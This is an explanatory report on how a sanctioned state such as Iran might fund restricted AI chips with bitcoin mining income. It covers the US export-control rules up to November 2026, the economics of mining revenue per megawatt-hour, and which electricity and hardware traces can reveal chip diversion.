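# Sanctions evasion, diverted AI chips and what monitoring of electricity and hardware can detect

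## Sanctions, mining and AI computing: the background

A government under sanctions has trouble selling goods abroad and collecting the money. If it has cheap electricity, it can instead run computers that earn, or "mine", cryptocurrency and spend the coins on imports. It may want to import the processors that train AI models, but the United States restricts who may buy the best ones. Mining and AI computing both use electricity and buildings full of computers to produce something valuable, and income from mining could in principle pay for AI computing.

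It is harder to establish whether any state has done this, because that involves three separate claims: that the state earns money from mining, that restricted chips reach it, and that it uses those chips for AI. A warehouse of mining machines is evidence for only the first claim. A smuggled server proves that smuggling occurred, but not that the state received the server or uses it for AI.

### Sanctions and export controls

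Sanctions are legal bans on trade or payments with a country, firm or person. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers American sanctions. Robinson (2021), in *How Iran Uses Bitcoin Mining to Evade Sanctions*, described an almost total US embargo on Iran, including a ban on Iranian imports and sanctions on Iranian banks, and reported that the country's oil exports had fallen 70 per cent over a decade.

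Export controls apply to goods and require a licence to send listed items to certain countries or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American system. According to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, whether a sale needs a licence generally depends on the item, the destination country, the user and the use. The controls still apply after the first sale if the item is re-exported to another country or transferred within one. They also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so the US can regulate a processor that a Taiwanese factory makes and a Malaysian company buys. Diversion is the movement of such hardware from its declared buyer, place or use to one that the rules forbid.

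Iran and North Korea face both kinds of restriction, while most Chinese companies face only the second. They can pay for things through ordinary banks but cannot freely buy the best AI chips, so Chinese chip buyers mostly don't have the payment problem that mining solves. In the three recent American smuggling cases that Morrison Foerster summarise, the chips were bound for China and the money came from there too, much of it by wire transfer.

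### The chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, responded by selling versions with slower links in China. On 17 October 2023, BIS closed that gap by dropping the link test and widened the list of countries. The 2023 rules also covered chips sent to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau, a phrase whose meaning lawyers now dispute. BIS said both sets of rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage.

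US policy on chip exports changed repeatedly in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration had also halted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits for China, in April, but it reversed that decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

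On 13 January 2026 BIS substantially loosened its controls by moving the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is just below Nvidia's best chip and, by one estimate, six times as powerful as the H20. Under the new terms, shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and each chip had to pass through a US testing laboratory, where it incurred a 25 per cent tariff. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes these terms and cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s.

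According to licensing figures released in November in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, dates the approvals to the six months from December 2025. Reuters could not establish how many of the approved chips had shipped, and Nvidia said it had since stopped sending H200s to China.

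The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and, for the first time in explicit terms, regulates the renting of computing abroad as well as the shipping of chips. (Under a recent executive order, US documents now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".) An advanced chip now needs a licence if any one of these conditions holds:

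- The chip is going to one of the roughly 40 countries that, by the count in The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), already required one, or to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS added because of diversion risk. Companies with an American parent can escape the requirement in those five countries if the seller files reports.
- The chip is for a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" state. That group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The destination makes no difference.
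- The seller knows that the chip is going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

The unit in the last condition is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Twelve million of these units equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among the destinations, with an exception for approved entities. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt. Data centres that already served restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get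 a licence.

BIS also maintains that some of this was already illegal, because the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rules covered chips abroad whose main remote user was a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats that as a retroactive prohibition, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's assertions contestable. Until this is settled, any estimate of how much diversion took place before November 2026 depends partly on how the estimator interprets that phrase.

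The rules may change again soon. In early December three more bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, none of them yet law, were on their way into the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### How mining turns electricity into money

Bitcoin has no central bookkeeper. About every ten minutes, one computer on the network, chosen by a kind of lottery, adds a block of recent transactions to the shared ledger. A mining machine takes a proposed block, attaches an arbitrary number, and runs the result through a fixed mathematical function whose output looks random. If the output falls below a set target, the block is valid and the miner wins. If it doesn't, the machine changes the number and tries again, trillions of times a second, so almost all of the electricity goes into failed attempts.

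The winner receives 3.125 new bitcoins (the amount since April 2024, which halves about every four years) plus the fees attached to the transactions. Every two weeks or so the software adjusts the target to keep the pace at ten minutes, however many machines have joined. The whole world's miners therefore share about 144 × 3.125 = 450 new coins a day, and a miner's expected income is its share of the guesses:

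$$\text{coins per day} \approx 450 \times \frac{\text{own hashrate}}{\text{network hashrate}}$$

Hashrate is the number of guesses per second. A country with one per cent of the world's hashrate expects to earn 4.5 coins a day, plus fees. If it doubles its machines while everyone else does the same, it uses twice the electricity to earn the same number of coins. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' guesses and pay each member a steady share of the rewards instead of rare large sums.

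The miner can then sell the coins on an exchange for dollars or another currency, or use them to pay a supplier who accepts them. Until then, the business needs no foreign customer and no bank, which makes it attractive to a sanctioned state. A country that cannot export its fuel can use it to power mining and sell the coins abroad instead. Robinson, a co-founder of the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic, put Iran's share of Bitcoin mining at 4.5 per cent in May 2021. The block reward was twice as large then, so that share meant about 40 new coins a day, and Robinson valued the trade at hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimate is old, and Iran has its own licensing rules for miners, but the mechanism is the same today.

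### Why a mining machine cannot train a model

Modern Bitcoin mining machines use application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips that contain thousands of copies of the circuit for one function and very little else. Training an AI model requires multiplying large tables of numbers, keeping billions of values in memory, adjusting them slightly after each batch of examples, and passing the results among many chips at high speed. Mining chips lack the multiplication circuits, memory and fast links needed for this work, and software cannot add them.

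A graphics processor (GPU) runs whatever program its owner loads. The H100 GPU combines arithmetic units with 80 gigabytes of fast memory and connections to neighbouring chips. Miners of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used GPUs in large numbers until September 2022. Those were mostly consumer graphics cards, whose small memories and slow links made them poorly suited to training large models. ASICs made GPUs uncompetitive for Bitcoin mining more than a decade ago.

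Mining sites can be reused for AI. A mining farm has a high-voltage connection, transformers and a right to draw many megawatts, which in many places can take years to obtain for a new data centre. Core Scientific, an American miner, began turning sites over to the AI cloud company CoreWeave in 2024. Conversion still takes substantial work, because mining machines can run in a shed with big fans, while AI servers need much denser cooling, good fibre links and more reliable power. A mining farm's grid connection is therefore evidence that AI chips could be housed there, but not that the farm has any.

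### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which a site draws electricity, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) measures the amount it uses. A site that draws 10 MW all day uses 240 MWh. Engineers size grid connections in megawatts, while utilities bill and governments subsidise electricity by the megawatt-hour.

IT power is the power that the computers alone draw. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of large data centres from satellite images and permits, puts total facility power 20 to 50 per cent higher because it includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI finds that sites draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average.

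Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. As a rule of thumb, each H100 needs 1 kilowatt of IT power. The chip takes up to 700 watts, and its share of the server takes most of the rest. So 10,000 H100s need about 10 MW of IT power, or 12 to 15 MW at the meter. They would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in three months at 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is close to outside estimates for the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

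The rule is rough. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, at 946 MW and 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kilowatts each. An Amazon site in Indiana, which uses different chips, draws 1,037 MW for 818,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.27 kilowatts each. A power reading alone therefore gives only a rough estimate of computing capacity, even when the observer knows that the building holds AI chips. By the same rule, the new American threshold of 750 H100s corresponds to about three-quarters of a megawatt, a tiny fraction of what the sites tracked by Epoch AI draw.

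### From electricity to a trained model

Put together, the suspected route has six links. Each leaves traces, and different people are in a position to see them.

| Link | Trace | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap power | A large load on the grid; transformers and cooling equipment | The utility; analysts with satellite images |
| Coins | A share of network hashrate; payouts on the public ledger | Mining pools, which can log members' internet addresses; blockchain analysts |
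| Foreign purchasing power | Transfers to exchanges or suppliers; sales for dollars | Exchanges and banks; investigators who can demand their records |
| Chips | Orders, invoices, customs declarations, serial numbers | Manufacturers, freight forwarders, customs officers |
| A working cluster | A building with enough power, cooling and network capacity; changes in its electricity draw | The utility; satellite analysts; inspectors on site |
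| A trained model | A public release or paid service; otherwise only internal logs | Users, if there is a release; otherwise the operator's staff |

The absence of some of these traces can also be evidence of diversion. According to Morrison Foerster, guidance that BIS published in May 2025 lists it as a warning sign if a site's power and cooling don't match the chips it claims to run. If a company has bought 10,000 H100s for a building with a 2 MW connection, the building can't power most of them, so they are probably somewhere else.

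The third link, between mining income and chip purchases, is the hardest to establish because money is interchangeable. A state that spends its bitcoins on food has more dollars left for servers, so mining could still have helped pay for chips even if an investigator traced every coin to a grain merchant. A payment in coins to a chip dealer also would not show that the state needed mining to afford the chips.

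States can also skip links in this chain. One with oil income can pay for chips without mining anything. It can also rent computing in another country, which Tang and Tran call a path of least resistance for restricted buyers. The evidence is then in a cloud company's billing records, with no shipment through customs and no new data centre at home. China has its own chipmakers, and its companies also had American licences for part of 2026. An H200 in a Shanghai data centre would once have been good evidence of smuggling, but an investigator now has to check first whether it was one of the 879,000 licensed chips.

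## What a subsidised megawatt earns and what hardware it can buy

A mining farm's income per megawatt-hour depends on four numbers: the coins that all miners together receive each day, the price of a coin, the world's total hashrate, and the energy that the farm's machines use per guess. An electricity subsidy therefore lowers the farm's bill without raising its income. The lower bill matters a great deal for mining but very little for AI.

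### Revenue per megawatt-hour

Let $C$ be the coins paid out per day, $P$ the price of a coin in dollars, $H$ the network's hashrate in petahashes per second (a petahash is a thousand trillion guesses), and $e$ the joules a machine uses per trillion guesses. One petahash per second then draws $e$ kilowatts, or $0.024e$ megawatt-hours a day, and the revenue per megawatt-hour is

$$R = \frac{C \times P}{H} \times \frac{1}{0.024\,e}$$

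The values for the end of November 2026 are:

- **Coins:** 453 a day. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026) counts 453.25 over the 144 blocks up to 30 November, of which fees made up less than one per cent.
- **Price:** about $59,000.
- **Hashrate:** 1,038,600 petahashes per second, from BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).
- **Energy:** about 20 joules per trillion guesses.

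The first three give $25.70 a day for each petahash per second, which miners call the hashprice. At 20 joules per terahash, a petahash per second uses 0.48 megawatt-hours a day, so a megawatt-hour earns about $54.

The energy figure is the least certain of the four, because nobody has a list of the world's mining machines. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* estimated 28.2 joules for June 2024. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) reports a Cambridge researcher's preliminary estimate of 190 terawatt-hours a year for the whole network in December 2025. That is a constant draw of 21.7 gigawatts, and dividing it by the hashrate at the time gives roughly 20 joules. The estimate rests mostly on a survey of companies with a little over half of the world's hashrate, and a sanctioned country's miners may well run older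 machines than the companies surveyed.

Older machines earn much less from the same electricity. Hashrate Index (2026), a data service of the mining company Luxor, publishes revenue by machine efficiency. The last column below applies the formula to the middle of each range (and to 12 joules for the newest machines).

| Joules per trillion guesses | $ per MWh, 31 August 2026 (Hashrate Index) | $ per MWh, 30 November 2026 (formula) |
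|---|---|---|
| Under 14 | 136 | 89 |
| 14–19 | 99 | 65 |
| 19–25 | 74 | 49 |
| 25–38 | 51 | 34 |

Revenue fell by a third in three months, mostly because the price of bitcoin fell. The network's regular adjustment of the target partly offsets such falls. On 14 November, after miners had switched machines off, the adjustment made mining 9 per cent easier, but enough machines came back that the adjustment two weeks later reversed most of that change.

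Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, reports that the American miner MARA pays 4 cents per kilowatt-hour ($40 per megawatt-hour), among the lowest rates in the industry. At November's prices, MARA would still lose money on any machine in the bottom row. A miner who pays half a cent ($5 per megawatt-hour) keeps $29 of the $34 those machines earn. Subsidised electricity lets a state run machines that others are scrapping, and keep running them when the price of bitcoin falls.

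### The $1,300 bitcoin

An often repeated claim about bitcoin mining in Iran is based on an industrial electricity price of half a cent per kilowatt-hour. Al Jouaid, writing in WIRED, put the cost of mining one bitcoin there at about $1,320, against a market price near $68,000, and called this a roughly 50-fold return. Middle East Forum's *How Iran’s Cryptocurrency Gamble Empowers the Revolutionary Guards and Drains the State* had earlier put the cost at $1,300, when a coin was worth $104,000.

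At half a cent per kilowatt-hour, $1,320 buys 264 megawatt-hours, about the amount needed to mine one bitcoin in 2021. Cambridge first estimated that year's network consumption at 104 terawatt-hours and later cut the figure to 89, as Blockworks' *Why did Cambridge revise its bitcoin electricity consumption index?* explains. Miners received about 328,500 new coins that year, so the revised estimate works out to 271 megawatt-hours per coin.

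Since then the network's consumption has doubled and the block reward has halved, so mining a coin takes about four times as much electricity. The inputs above give 1,100 megawatt-hours per coin. MARA's accounts provide a check that doesn't depend on a survey. The company spent $38,690 on electricity per coin, which at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour is about 970 megawatt-hours.

The Iranian electricity bill for one coin is therefore nearer $5,500 than $1,320, and the 50-fold return falls to about 11-fold at a coin price of $59,000. With machines that use 30 joules, the bill is about $8,250 and the multiple is seven. These multiples compare income only with the electricity bill, so they aren't returns in the ordinary sense, which would also count the cost of the machines, the building, repairs and staff.

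Al Jouaid also writes that Iranian mining draws 2,000 megawatts and earns about $1 billion a year, which is inconsistent with the article's cost per coin. If a coin took 264 megawatt-hours, 2,000 megawatts would produce 66,000 coins a year, which is 40 per cent of all new bitcoin and worth $4.5 billion at the article's price. At 1,100 megawatt-hours per coin, the same load produces about 16,000 coins, worth $1.1 billion. The annual income is therefore plausible if the machines are of average efficiency and run continuously, but the cost per coin dates from 2021 and is out of date.

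### A year's income from 100 megawatts

A state that ran a 100 MW mining farm all year would use 876,000 megawatt-hours and, earning $54 from each, take in about $47 million. It would take in $78 million with the newest machines and $30 million with the oldest. The electricity would cost $4.4 million at half a cent per kilowatt-hour. The calculation below errs in the state's favour by ignoring that and every other cost, and assumes the state spends the whole $47 million on AI chips.

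The price of a chip depends on who is selling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the largest American smuggling case, over $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, involved about 80,000 chips, or $31,000 each. At that price, which is what the manufacturer charged, the farm's income would buy 1,500 chips. Smugglers charge more. In the four sets of deals for which Epoch AI lists both chip counts and resale values, buyers in China paid $42,000 to $52,000 per chip. At those prices, the farm could buy 900 to 1,100. An Iranian buyer would probably pay even more, since China has a large grey market where selling these chips isn't illegal.

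A round 1,000 H100s need 1 MW of IT power, at the rule of thumb of one kilowatt each. Nvidia's newer B200 takes closer to 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server. With cooling and other overhead, a cluster of 1,000 chips draws between 1.2 and 2.7 MW at the meter, while the farm that paid for it draws 100 MW.

That ratio, around 40 or 80 to one, is a problem for anyone monitoring the route from mining to AI, because it makes the farm far easier to find than the chips. The farm needs a high-voltage connection and gives off 100 MW of heat, day and night. The cluster that a year of its income could buy would fit in one hall and use about as much power as a large hospital.

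A thousand chips is more than the 750 H100s at which the new American rule on remote access begins to apply, but well short of the 10,000 H100s that could do a GPT-4-sized training run in three months. The cheapest of the four sets of deals, $1 billion of mostly newer chips sold in China in mid-2025, works out at about $23,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the 10,000 would cost $230 million, or nearly five years of the farm's income, and the first chips would be old by the time the last were bought.

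At Iran's reported 2,000 MW, these figures would be twenty times higher, or some 20,000 chips a year in buildings that draw 25 to 55 MW. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the state collects every coin, including those of private and illegal miners, and spends nothing on food, medicine or weapons. The real number is probably far lower.

### What the subsidy costs the state

The government set the price at half a cent per kilowatt-hour, but the electricity costs the country whatever else it could have done with the fuel.

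Robinson presented mining as a way for Iran to "export" oil that it couldn't sell, and the formula gives the price per barrel. A barrel of crude holds about 1.7 megawatt-hours of heat. A power station that turns 35 per cent of that into electricity produces 0.6 megawatt-hours, which earns about $32 from mining. So the state does better by mining only if it would otherwise have received less than $32 for the barrel, after discounts, middlemen and shipping. With the oldest machines, the break-even price is about $20. Neither figure accounts for the cost of the mining machines.

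The 100 MW farm burns the equivalent of about 1.5 million barrels of oil a year. If the state could have sold them for $60 each, it gave up $88 million of oil for $47 million of bitcoin. Mining is a much better deal where the fuel has no other buyer. Gas that an oilfield would otherwise burn off at the wellhead, for example, costs almost nothing to use. Iran's power stations run mostly on gas, which is harder to export than oil, so the true cost there is somewhere between these two cases. It also varies by season, because households need the same gas in a cold winter.

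Mining also adds to Iran's power shortages. The Middle East Forum puts the country's electricity shortfall at up to 15,000 MW in winter and 25,000 MW in summer. A mining load of 2,000 MW would be 13 per cent of the winter shortfall and 8 per cent of the summer one. Tavanir, the state grid operator, blames miners for about 20 per cent, but it has an obvious incentive to blame others for the power cuts. Even at 8 per cent, factories stand idle so that mining machines can run, and estimates of mining revenue don't include the lost output.

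A mining farm can switch off within minutes and lose only income, so in principle it suits a strained grid well, and Iran does order seasonal shutdowns. But the subsidy that attracts miners also makes them very reluctant to stop, because a miner who pays $5 for a megawatt-hour and earns $54 from it gives up $49 for each one he doesn't use.

### The same megawatt with AI chips

A megawatt at the meter can run roughly 670 to 830 H100s. If each earned only one dollar an hour, they would bring in $670 to $830 per megawatt-hour, at least twelve times what mining earns. Revenue alone therefore doesn't explain why anyone with cheap electricity would still mine.

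The main reason is the cost of the hardware. Around 750 H100s for that megawatt cost $23 million at the manufacturer's price. *Bitcoin-Miner* (2026), a German stock-market report, cites an estimate by the investment firm CoinShares that building an AI site costs $8–15 million per megawatt, against $0.7–1 million for a mining site. The AI figure can't include the chips, which alone would cost more. A site owner who rents out only the building and power, to a tenant who supplies the chips, earns far less. Another estimate in the same report puts those earnings at about twice what mining brings in per megawatt.

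Subsidised electricity saves little compared with the price of an AI chip. An H100, including its share of the server and cooling, uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $960 at an ordinary commercial price of 8 cents each and $60 at half a cent. The subsidy therefore saves $900 a year on a chip that costs $31,000. A smuggler's mark-up of $11,000 to $21,000 equals 12 to 23 years of that saving. A cryptocurrency miner does need the subsidy, because a megawatt-hour that costs $80 at the commercial price would earn only $54.

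Cheap power gives a sanctioned state an advantage in cryptocurrency mining but almost none in AI, where its problem is getting hold of chips.

### Converting a mining site

The state might also put AI chips into the mining farm itself. American miners have been doing this on a large scale, and the TheEnergyMag article and the companies' results show what it takes:

- **Chips.** The owner has to buy every processor new.
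- **Cooling.** A single cabinet of recent AI servers can give off more than 100 kilowatts, and removing that takes liquid cooling and often a water supply.
- **Networking.** A mining machine exchanges only a trickle of data with its pool, so a site may have neither the fibre nor the internal links that AI servers need.
- **Reliable supply.** A miner who loses power for an hour loses an hour's income. A training run stops and has to restart from its last saved state, so operators install batteries and generators. In a country with a shortfall of 25,000 MW this may be the hardest item on the list after the chips.

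Core Scientific, which began handing sites to CoreWeave in 2024, is the best documented case of a bitcoin miner moving to AI hosting. Its revenue from housing other companies' AI hardware reached $215.4 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from $15 million a year earlier, according to CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality*. It has cut its mining fleet by almost half and plans to stop mining altogether by the end of the year. The change has taken more than two years, even though Core Scientific had a rich tenant, legal access to chips and access to American capital markets.

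Most miners are far from that. Only about 10 per cent of those in the Cambridge survey had used any of their power for AI, and they named capital as the largest obstacle. TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* reports that Riot Platforms earned $23.2 million from data centres and $113.7 million from mining.

The shift also helps sanctioned miners. The hashrate of the listed companies in that analysis fell by 13.4 per cent in the first half of 2026, and every machine that leaves the network gives those that remain a larger share of the mining rewards. VanEck's *Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) calls state-run miners the natural successors to the American ones. VanEck is an investment firm that holds bitcoin, so it has an interest in mining continuing, but miners with the cheapest power do have an advantage.

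At CoinShares' prices, converting the whole 100 MW farm would cost $0.8–1.5 billion excluding chips, which is 17 to 32 years of its mining income, so nobody would fund it from mining. A state that wanted to house its 1,000 chips could instead wall off part of the farm, convert 2 MW for $16–30 million, and leave the other 98 MW mining. From outside, the site would look much the same.

### Cheap power for AI directly

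A government that already has chips can subsidise a data centre's electricity instead of using the power to mine cryptocurrency. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Chinese provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting the electricity bills of some large data centres by up to half, on condition that they used Chinese chips. The subsidies followed complaints from operators that domestic processors needed 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same output, and had little to do with paying for hardware.

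A 50 per cent discount more than covers that gap. An operator who uses 1.3 to 1.5 times the electricity at half the price pays 65 to 75 per cent of what it would have cost to power the H20s at the full rate. For a 100 MW data centre that would otherwise pay 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the discount is worth $35 million a year, not far below the revenue of a mining farm of the same size. That is only a few hundred dollars a year per chip, so the discount can make a Chinese processor cheaper to run but can't make up for one that is much slower or that the factory can't deliver.

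The condition also affects monitoring. To grant the discount honestly, a local official has to find out which chips a data centre runs, which leaves a record. An operator with smuggled Nvidia servers must either pay the full price for electricity or lie to the local government about its chips.

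## State mining programmes in sanctioned and unsanctioned countries

Governments with cheap electricity take part in mining in different ways. Bhutan's sovereign wealth fund owns mining machines, Ethiopia's state utility sells power to foreign miners, Russia registers and taxes private miners, and Iran makes its licensed miners sell their coins to the central bank. A country's share of the world's hashrate can therefore greatly overstate what its government earns, most clearly in Iran.

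### Iran's licensed miners

Iran recognised mining as a legal industry in August 2019. According to *Iran and cryptocurrency* (Lob, 2022), licensed miners received cheap power from 2020 and in return had to sell their coins to the central bank, which used them to pay for imports. The bank also banned trading in coins from foreign miners. The state gained coins it could spend abroad, but it had to buy them, so their full value wasn't profit.

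Licensed miners' power was cheap by world standards but not by Iranian ones, because the cabinet tied their tariff to the price at which Iran exports electricity, well above what households and factories pay. The head of the grid operator Tavanir puts that export value at about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour ($100 per megawatt-hour), according to *برق مشترکان بدهکارِ استفادهکننده از برق غیرمجاز قطع میشود*, a report by the Iranian news agency ILNA. Mining earned about $54 per megawatt-hour at the end of November 2026, so a miner who paid the full export value would lose $46 on every megawatt-hour before paying for machines. The tariff in force may well be lower, but a miner who can get power at the household or factory price has a reason not to apply for a licence.

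Seasonal shutdowns have also become routine for licensed miners since the government banned mining nationwide in May 2021, during a run of blackouts. Tavanir now cuts off licensed farms from the start of the Iranian month of Khordad to the end of Shahrivar, roughly 22 May to 22 September, according to ILNA's *برنامه برای شناسایی بیش از ۵۰۰ هزار ماینر غیرمجاز*.

The licensed sector is small. Tavanir counted 50 licensed centres at the time of the first ban, drawing 209 MW in total (Sykes, 2021). Other counts are far higher, with Lob reporting over a thousand licensed miners and Middle East Forum reporting licences for more than 10,000 facilities in 2022. These counts can all be right if most licences never led to working farms. Hadi Sefidmou, the Tavanir official in charge of mining, described licensed consumption in 2026 as "very limited", according to a report in the Tehran newspaper Kayhan,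 *«استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز» عامل ۳۰ درصد از ناترازی برق کشور*.

If the licensed farms still drew 209 MW and ran for the eight months a year that the rules allow, they would earn about $65 million at November's prices. That is roughly the most the central bank could collect through its legal channel, and a small fraction of the $1 billion a year that press reports attribute to Iranian mining.

### Iran's unlicensed miners

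Most of the rest comes from people who mine without permission. Sefidmou estimates that unlicensed miners run more than 500,000 machines and draw more than 2,000 MW. He says one machine uses 2,650 kilowatt-hours a month, as much as ten homes. At that rate, half a million machines would draw about 1,800 MW, which roughly agrees with his estimate.

According to Sefidmou, more than 90 per cent of these miners steal their electricity by tampering with meters, connecting cables ahead of the meter, or tapping the distribution network directly. They pay nothing for power, less than even the half a cent per kilowatt-hour used in the usual calculations. They run all year, including the months when licensed farms are off. They do not have to sell their coins to the central bank, so the state loses the electricity and has no claim on the bitcoin.

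Tavanir's records show that inspectors and police have seized 291,108 machines from 16,118 sites since the Iranian year that began in March 2020, with a combined draw of 1,018 MW. That is an average of 18 machines and 63 kilowatts per site, which fits in a house or a workshop. Sefidmou says the provinces with the most mining are Khuzestan, Tehran, East Azerbaijan and Razavi Khorasan, partly because machines are easy to bring across a nearby border and partly because the local grid is strong or blackouts are rarer.

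Iran's government has mostly responded with raids and rewards. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the head of the state electricity company offered $725 in December 2024 for reports of unlicensed farms and estimated that there were 230,000 unlicensed machines. Tavanir's later estimate is more than twice that, so either the rewards didn't work or the earlier estimate was far too low.

Iran's penalties for unlicensed mining have been weak. Javan's *استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز معادل مصرف برق ۴ استان* describes a bill that would add a penal code article against using electricity for mining without permission. The Russian news agency Prime reported on 2 December 2026, in *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей*, that members of parliament had amended the law to make unlicensed mining illegal. An Iranian bill also needs the approval of the Guardian Council,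 a body of clerics and jurists, before it takes effect.

### The Revolutionary Guards

Tavanir's seizures can't show whether the largest unlicensed farms belong to people its inspectors can't raid. The group most often suspected of owning such farms is the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces that also controls many businesses.

Middle East Forum, an American advocacy think tank, claims that when the energy ministry tried to close an illegal mining operation in 2021, the Guards resisted with weapons and the intelligence ministry did not answer the energy ministry's request for help. It also claims that parliament gave military institutions the right to their own electricity connections a year later. It infers that the Guards can now divert subsidised or free power to mining with little oversight. The inference is reasonable, but the right to a connection does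 not show that the Guards have used one for mining.

American sanctions notices document the Guards' use of cryptocurrency much better than their mining of it. In June 2026 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and three smaller ones. Its notice *Economic Fury Targets Iran’s Largest Digital Asset Exchange for Terror Finance* links Nobitex to transactions by the Guards and by ransomware groups affiliated with them. *Treasury Sanctions Crypto Exchanges Funding Iran’s IRGC and Enabling Illicit Finance*, from August, reports that the Guards' addresses sent over $1 million to another exchange, Shelbit, and received over $2 million from it. Neither notice mentions mining, though both would have been natural places to expose a mining farm run by the Guards. The Treasury may know of some that it hasn't made public.

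The Treasury can now act against miners without proving a link to the Guards. On 24 August 2026 its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) applied an existing executive order to Iran's entire digital asset sector. The determination lets OFAC sanction anyone it finds to operate in that sector (OFAC, 2026). A foreign company that runs a mining farm in Iran would be an obvious candidate. It is less clear whether a company that only sells machines to Iranians would count.

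### The war of 2026

American and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026 and hit parts of the energy system. A payments executive told Al Jouaid that mining machines stop when the power becomes intermittent.

Two accounts conflict on how many mining machines stopped. Frances, in *Iran Bitcoin Hashrate Drops 77% Over the Past Quarter Amid Conflict*, reports a Hashrate Index estimate that Iran's hashrate fell from about 9 exahashes per second to 2 as about 427,000 machines went offline. Tavanir's estimate barely changed. Press reports put mining at 2,000 MW before the damage was clear, and Sefidmou still cited more than 2,000 MW of unlicensed mining after the Iranian new year in March.

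Besides disagreeing about the war, the two sources imply very different levels of power use. Ordinary machines, at 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, need only 180 to 270 MW to produce 9 exahashes per second, about a tenth of Tavanir's figure. Hashrate Index's own numbers are also hard to reconcile, because 7 exahashes per second from 427,000 machines is 16 trillion guesses per second each, about as slow as a machine from 2016.

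The accounts may differ because Hashrate Index mainly covers the larger, licensed farms. Its pre-war estimate happens to match the 209 MW that those farms drew in 2021. The strikes disrupted the industrial grid connections these farms depend on, while machines in houses and workshops could restart whenever local power returned. This explanation is a guess, and the real size of the fall is unknown.

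### Russia

Russia's largest mining companies are private. On 20 April 2022, two months after the invasion of Ukraine, the US Treasury sanctioned one of them, BitRiver, along with ten of its Russian subsidiaries. BitRiver, a hosting company with a Swiss parent and large sites in Siberia, was the first mining company the United States sanctioned.

BitRiver rented out space and power for other people's machines, so most of the coins went to its customers, many of them abroad. One customer, the American company Compass Mining, cut ties immediately after the sanctions and said it would try to sell about $30 million of its machines in Siberia. The Treasury's legal basis for the sanctions was that BitRiver operated in Russia's technology sector. It also argued that such companies "help Russia monetize its natural resources", and that they were vulnerable to sanctions because they depended on imported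 machines and ordinary payments. In its notice, the Treasury did not accuse BitRiver of paying for any particular import with mined coins.

President Putin signed Russia's first cryptocurrency mining law in August 2024, and it took effect that November. Businesses that mine must join a register kept by the tax service and report the coins they receive. Households can mine without registering if they use less than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month, enough for two modern machines. Russia taxes miners but, unlike Iran, doesn't make them sell their coins to the central bank.

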